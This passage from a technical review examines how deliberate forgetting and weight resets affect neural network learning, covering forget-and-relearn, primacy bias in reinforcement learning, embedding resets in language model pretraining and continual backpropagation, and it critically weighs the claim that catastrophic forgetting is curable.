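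Losing the old skill matters little to a developer who wants a specialist and keeps a copy of the original model, but the exchange would be a poor one for a model that needs both skills. When the smaller model learned psychology while unlearning mathematics, its psychology score rose by 2.9 points and it lost 61% of its mathematics score. If it had answered 20% of the mathematics questions correctly before, it lost about 12 points. The exchange would then raise total correct answers only if psychology questions were more than four times as common as mathematics questions.

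### Forgetting by age or by relevance

Fading by age works best if users need only the recent tasks. Bonnet and colleagues scored their method mainly on the latest five of 200 tasks, which matches the length of its memory. The method that never forgot had a higher average over all 200, though it scored below 70% on the latest five.

Skills that are needed only at long intervals are harder to protect. If a skill is needed for every twelfth task, its stored importance falls to 28% between uses with γ at 0.9, and to 0.02% with γ at 0.5. The skill may still survive if the tasks in between don't need the same weights, but the penalty gives it little protection. A single γ for the whole network can't make importance decay more slowly for rare skills than for common ones.

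Choosing γ also takes knowledge of later tasks. Schwarz and colleagues picked the value with the best average accuracy on held-out data from all 50 alphabets. In practical use, γ has to be set before the later tasks arrive.

Choosing what to forget by relevance avoids discarding knowledge merely because it is old. But active forgetting and the conflict score are both based on how much old knowledge hinders the current task, not on how useful it will be later. In the cosmology case, the link between small-scale clumping and σ₈ was an obstacle in simulations where neutrinos have mass, but it remained correct for those with massless neutrinos. A network that had to analyse both kinds of simulation would need to learn when the link applies.

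Judging future use would require forecasting how often each skill will be needed and how much harm losing it would do, as with the earlier example of a monitoring model that has room for only one of two skills.

Developers can avoid the worst errors without predicting the future value of every weight. Bonnet and colleagues suggest combining gradual forgetting with replay of a tiny store of rare but critical examples. The monitoring model's store could hold recordings of its rare fault, while everything else fades. Developers would still have to identify such faults in advance, which is easier than predicting the value of every weight, but the store wouldn't protect any skill they overlooked.

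## Forgetting and resetting as aids to learning

Pruning and fading penalties give up some performance on an old task to help a network learn a new one. Forgetting can also help a network learn a single task that never changes, even if the network has spare capacity. In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) studied "forget-and-relearn" methods, which repeatedly erase part of what a network has learned and then retrain it on the same data.

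Their definition of a forgetting operation has two conditions:

1. The operation always lowers the network's accuracy on its training data, if that accuracy was above chance.
2. The network still holds some information about the data afterwards. Formally, the mutual information between the network and the data is above zero.

Suppose a network classifies all its training images correctly, choosing from ten possible answers. A reset that lowers its accuracy to 60% is a forgetting operation. A reset that leaves accuracy at 100% is not, and neither is giving every weight a new random value, because that erases everything the network learned.

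Zhou and colleagues propose that relearning strengthens features that are useful under many conditions. Each round starts from partly random weights, so a feature that works only with particular other weights tends to disappear, while a more general one gets stronger. If this is right, a good forgetting operation should mainly remove knowledge that generalises badly.

### What a disturbed network loses first

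To find out what such operations remove, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits. At each training step they copied the network, disturbed the copy's weights and measured its accuracy on two groups of training images. In one test, they compared the 10% of images that had been given random labels with the rest. In another, they compared difficult images with the rest, counting as difficult the 10% for which the network's top answer had the smallest lead over its second choice. The disturbed copies lost more accuracy on the mislabelled and difficult images than on the others, even when the original network got all of them right.

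A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern. The table covers only images that the network classified correctly before the disturbance.

| Disturbance | Accuracy on easy images | Accuracy on difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 20% of weights set to zero | 100% | 90.3% |
| Smallest 30% set to zero | 99.7% | 80.1% |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| Random 20% given new random values | 45.6% | 17.9% |

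The result for difficult images follows partly from how difficulty is defined, since a small lead is easier to overturn. The mislabelled images are better evidence. A network can learn a random label only by memorising the image, so the forgetting of these labels suggests that memorised details are more fragile than general features.

Some operations do more selective damage than others. On CIFAR-10, setting small weights to zero and resetting the rest to their values from before training reduced accuracy to near chance, with little difference between easy and difficult images. The difference was larger when the remaining weights were reset only to their values from the third pass through the data.

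Hooker and colleagues found that pruning also does the most damage on unusual images. This is a drawback in a finished network, but forget-and-relearn trains the network on those images again to help it relearn them with more general features.

### Resetting the later layers

Knowledge evolution, a 2021 method by Taha and colleagues, splits each layer's weights into two parts. Before each round of training, it keeps one part and resets the other to new random values. Zhou and colleagues instead reset every layer from a chosen depth up to the output. They based this on a finding by Baldock and colleagues that a network's early layers contain enough information to classify easy images, while difficult ones need the later layers.

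They tested both methods on five photo datasets with few images per class (only ten in the flower dataset). The table shows accuracy on new images for an 18-layer network in the longest runs. Each round lasted 200 passes through the data, and the long training without resets used the same total number of passes as the methods with resets.

| Photographs | One round | Long training, no resets | Knowledge evolution | Later-layer resets |
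|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 51.0% | 66.9% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| Birds | 58.9% | 70.5% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Aircraft | 57.2% | 65.3% | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 56.0% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| Dogs | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.9% | 68.5% |

On flowers, later-layer resets gained almost 20 points over a single round of training, but 16 of those points came from the extra training. Knowledge evolution did worse than long training on all five collections under the first training objective, but better on aircraft, indoor scenes and dogs when the researchers used a different one. Later-layer resets also beat long training on all five collections under the second objective, by 3.9 to 7.4 points.

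Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of knowledge evolution to a lack of forgetting. After the first few rounds, training accuracy stayed near 100% immediately after each reset. The network had evidently learned to do without the weights that the method kept resetting, so the resets no longer met the definition of a forgetting operation.

Later-layer resets didn't help everywhere either. The next table shows results for larger collections and shorter runs.

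| Photographs and network | One round | Long training, no resets | Later-layer resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet50 | 54.37% | 51.16% | 56.12% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.09% | 96.32% | 95.91% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 95.21% | 95.68% | 95.52% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 81.20% | 81.29% | 80.95% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77.12% | 78.12% | 78.13% |

Resets produced no significant gain on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-100 both have 500 training images per class, so the amount of data per class can't explain why resets helped on Tiny-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100. Overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new data, is a more likely reason. Longer training without resets lowered accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet but not on CIFAR, so there was probably more overfitting on Tiny-ImageNet for the resets to undo. The networks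 and training schedules also differed, though.

Zhou and colleagues also studied pairs of networks that invent a language. A "sender" describes an object's colour and shape in two symbols, and a "receiver" has to pick out the object. The researchers wanted a regular language, in which each symbol always stands for the same colour or shape, because it can also describe new combinations. When they taught a sender regular names for half of the objects and scrambled names for the rest, disturbing its weights did more damage to the scrambled names. When the sender and receiver invented their own language, partly resetting both networks periodically made the language more regular than resetting only the receiver.

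### Overfitting to early experience

Overfitting can do more lasting harm in reinforcement learning, because the agent's behaviour determines what data it collects next. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it many times. Early experiences stay in the buffer longest, so the agent trains on them most. Nikishin and colleagues define "primacy bias" as the tendency to overfit these experiences and then fail to learn from later ones.

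In an extreme case of this effect, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, trained on them 100,000 times and then continued training normally. It had still not recovered after nearly a million further steps.

In another test, an agent that trained nine times per step performed badly. The researchers gave the data it had collected to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough to learn from, and the first agent's network had prevented it from learning.

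As a remedy, they reset the last layers of the agent's network at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. For small networks, they reset all the layers. The table shows each agent's average score over the middle half of the results, with the best settings found for that agent.

| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Simulated robots, given positions and speeds | 501 | 656 |
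| DrQ | Simulated robots, given images | 569 | 762 |

The gains are between 26% and 34%. The gain for SAC is less certain than the others because the 95% confidence intervals of its two scores overlap.

Resets helped most when agents trained many times on each new experience. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score, but they made no real difference on tasks where the ordinary agent already did well. Two common remedies for overfitting, penalizing large weights and randomly switching off units during training, didn't overcome the primacy bias as resets did.

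Some of the benefit of resetting may come from helping the network escape a failed solution rather than from removing overfitting. In one task with rare rewards, an agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts, but its network had collapsed and learned nothing from these successes. With resets, the agent learned the task almost perfectly.

### Resetting word embeddings in pretraining

A model can also practise recovering from a loss. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, used this to make an English language model easier to adapt to other languages. An earlier method by Artetxe and colleagues does this by replacing only the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. It works in four steps:

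1. Pretrain the model on English.
2. Freeze the rest of the model (the body) and train new embeddings on text in the new language.
3. Separately, train the body on an English version of the task, such as answering questions, with the English embeddings frozen.
4. Combine the new embeddings with the trained body.

This works well with plenty of text in the new language, but performance drops sharply below about 10 million tokens. Chen and colleagues suspected that the body had come to depend on one set of embeddings. They therefore reset the embeddings to new random values every 1,000 updates during pretraining, which lasted 125,000 updates. The loss jumped after each reset, then fell as the model learned new embeddings. The body was never reset, so it had to learn to work with many different sets.

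They compared RoBERTa models, which learn to fill in missing words, with and without these resets. Each model had 5 million tokens of text for each new language.

| Test | Other languages, standard | Other languages, with resets | English, standard | English, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 53.3 | 62.7 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| MLQA (questions about a text) | 34.3 | 43.4 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
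| XQuAD (questions about a text) | 36.1 | 49.0 | – | – |

Chen and colleagues report average relative gains of 21%, 34% and 61%. These averages give the most weight to languages in which the standard model did very badly, such as Turkish on XQuAD, where the score rose from 13.0 to 41.4. The average scores themselves rose by 18%, 27% and 36%.

Languages unlike English gained the most. With resets, XNLI accuracy in Thai rose from 35.3%, close to guessing among three answers, to 59.7%. In Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. The models with resets also adapted faster. After 5,000 updates in the new language, they averaged 57.8% on XNLI, compared with 37.2% for the standard models.

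The resets lower English scores by about one point or less. Adapting to a new language need not lower them further, since a developer can save the English embeddings and restore them when needed.

The benefit depends on a shortage of text. Earlier studies adapted standard models with far more data and reached about 66% on XNLI, higher than the models with resets reached on 5 million tokens. Chen and colleagues left open whether the method works for models that predict the next token, as most current language models do.

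Frati's dissertation, *Zap it, Tune it, Learn it*, explores a similar routine of repeatedly resetting and relearning weights, called "zapping", as preparation for continual learning and for transfer to new subjects. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that resetting selected weights of image networks after pretraining rather than during it, just before fine-tuning, improved accuracy and shortened training.

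### Continual backpropagation

All these methods reset large parts of a network at once. Continual backpropagation instead replaces one hidden unit at a time to prevent loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn new tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, first showed how severe this loss can be. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Ordinary networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a network without hidden layers, and some did worse.

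One cause is that units die. Many networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative. If such a unit outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can't revive it. After 800 tasks with scrambled digits, up to a quarter of the units were dead in one setting. The weights had also grown, and more units had become redundant.

Continual backpropagation adds a second step to ordinary training. After each gradient step, it updates a utility score for every hidden unit:

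utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.2 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the last term. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 contributes 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. The second unit is more active but has less influence on the next layer, so it would be replaced first.

The algorithm gives the chosen unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first, although the old unit's small contribution disappears. A new unit has a utility of zero, so the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a set number of steps, such as 1,000. Replacements are rare. In one experiment, the replacement rate was 0.00001 per unit per step, or about one replacement every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units.

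On the series of ImageNet pairs, continual backpropagation kept its accuracy high over 5,000 tasks and outperformed the alternatives. Dohare and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time. With all 100 classes, the ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch. Continual backpropagation closed this gap and reached 76.1% accuracy.

The third test used a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. With ordinary training, its performance got worse and worse when the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. Performance also collapsed when the friction stayed constant, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

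Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a continual source of randomness to keep learning, but their own results are more mixed. A penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also maintained plasticity on the ImageNet pairs, though it only slowed the decline on scrambled digits. In image transformers, methods that control the optimiser's steps tended to preserve plasticity better than resetting individual units, according to *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026). Researchers have not agreed on why networks lose plasticity, as *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) notes. That paper proposes an explanation based on the curvature of the loss.

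The algorithm may also need to choose what to reset differently in different networks. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) examines resetting single weights instead of whole units. In networks whose units have outputs between −1 and 1, a unit stuck near 1 gets a high utility score for its large output, even though its gradient is almost zero and it can hardly learn. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) therefore replaces |output| in the utility formula with 1 − output², which is close to zero for such a unit.

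### Is catastrophic forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton claimed in the Sequoia Capital interview that the ideas behind continual backpropagation can cure forgetting. This goes beyond the 2024 study he co-wrote, because none of its main experiments measures whether a network keeps an old skill without further training on it.

In the ImageNet series, Dohare and colleagues tested each task only right after training on it, then reset the output weights for the next one. A network that forgot everything between tasks could have scored just as well. In the CIFAR-100 test, they kept the old classes in the training data "to focus on plasticity rather than on forgetting". The ant's score depended only on how well it walked on the current floor.

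The algorithm also does not stop gradient descent from overwriting useful weights. A high utility protects a unit from replacement, but training still changes its weights. The earlier model with two weights has no hidden units to replace, so continual backpropagation is the same as ordinary gradient descent there, and training on task B would still spoil the answer on task A.

The utility score quickly loses information about old tasks. With a decay factor of 0.99, a unit's past contributions count for 37% of their original value after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Each ImageNet task took 3,000 steps. A unit that responds only to images from an earlier task would soon have a low score and could be replaced, even if that task later returned.

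Elsayed and Mahmood make a related point about methods that add noise to maintain plasticity, which they say may still suffer from catastrophic forgetting. Their own method uses utility to protect weights from both noise and gradient descent:

change in a weight = −learning rate × (slope + noise) × (1 − utility)

Here, a weight's utility is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the loss would rise without that weight. A weight with a utility of 1 doesn't change, while one with a utility of 0 gets the full gradient step and the full noise. The paper also describes a version in which utility reduces only the noise. According to the paper, this version can maintain plasticity but can't prevent forgetting, because gradients still change the useful weights. The same is true of continual backpropagation.

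Elsayed and Mahmood report that their full method reduced forgetting as well as loss of plasticity. This comes closer to supporting Sutton's statement, but they measured average performance on new data as it arrived. That doesn't directly test retention, because a network can also do well by relearning old features quickly.

Their method also has to estimate utility from data it has already seen. In the two-weight model, setting the second weight to zero wouldn't change the loss on B, and setting the first to zero would lower it. Neither weight seems worth protecting based on B's data alone, although the solution for A uses both. Averaging utility over past data would protect them for a while, but the protection would fade if A didn't return.

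Protecting the useful parts of a network and renewing the rest could well help solve catastrophic forgetting. So far, however, the evidence shows only that continual backpropagation helps networks keep learning, not that it helps them retain what they have already learned.

### Lost information or fresh weights

A reset removes information and supplies fresh weights, and either could explain the benefit. With continual backpropagation, fresh weights are the more likely explanation, because the units it replaces contribute very little. Suppose two hidden units have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Plain gradient descent changes both in the same way at every step, so they stay identical and together compute nothing that one unit couldn't. Giving one of them new random weights would make them differ. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes such traps mathematically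 as regions of weight settings that gradient descent can't leave once it enters them.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the agents benefited from losing what their networks had learned, but periodically emptying the replay buffer, which stores their experience, badly harmed performance. Nikishin and colleagues also found that resets helped even when each one used the same random numbers, so the benefit didn't depend on drawing better starting weights.

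The image experiments give a more surprising answer. Zhou and colleagues repeated their flower experiment with parts of the network frozen:

| What they did in each new round | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Froze the early layers, reset and retrained the later ones | No significant improvement |
| Reset the later layers to new random values and froze them there, trained the early ones | Significant improvement |
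| As above, but with the same random values in every round | Much less improvement |

In the second and third rows, the output layer could still learn. If the benefit came only from removing memorised details from the later layers, the first set-up should have worked, but it did not. The early layers improved because they had to work with different later layers in each round. Chen and colleagues think something similar happened in their language models, where the body improved because the embeddings kept changing. In both cases, the benefit depends on how the part of the network that is kept responds to losing the other part.

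Which layers are reset also matters. Resetting the early layers of the image network instead of the later ones gave worse results than long training without resets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the early-layer version reset at most 25% of the weights, compared with 75% in the standard version.

One way to separate the two explanations is to reset a network and then train it to imitate the original network, which restores most of its behaviour but not its weights. A 2021 method by Igl and colleagues does this for reinforcement learning agents, and Chen and colleagues list it among the resets that improved generalisation. This suggests that fresh weights can help even when a network keeps much of what it had learned. However, imitation is never perfect, so the new network may have lost some harmful details.

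### What resets cost

Forget-and-relearn requires much more training. The longest runs took about ten times as much as a single round, and the developer also has to find out which layers to reset, usually by trying up to six options. On the flowers dataset, accuracy after one round is 51% with or without the method. After ten rounds, it is four points higher with resets than with longer training alone.

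Continual backpropagation adds little computation because it needs only a utility score and an age for each hidden unit and seldom replaces a unit. Resetting embeddings doesn't lengthen pretraining, and it shortens later adaptation to a new language.

In reinforcement learning, resets take almost no computation, but they help most when the agent trains many times on each experience. Making 32 updates per step instead of one takes 32 times as much training computation. This can be worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, as it is with physical robots.

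Performance also drops briefly after each reset. A simulated robot usually recovered within a few thousand steps, but a real one could damage itself in that time. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the reset network on stored experience before it acts again, or letting the old network share control for a while.
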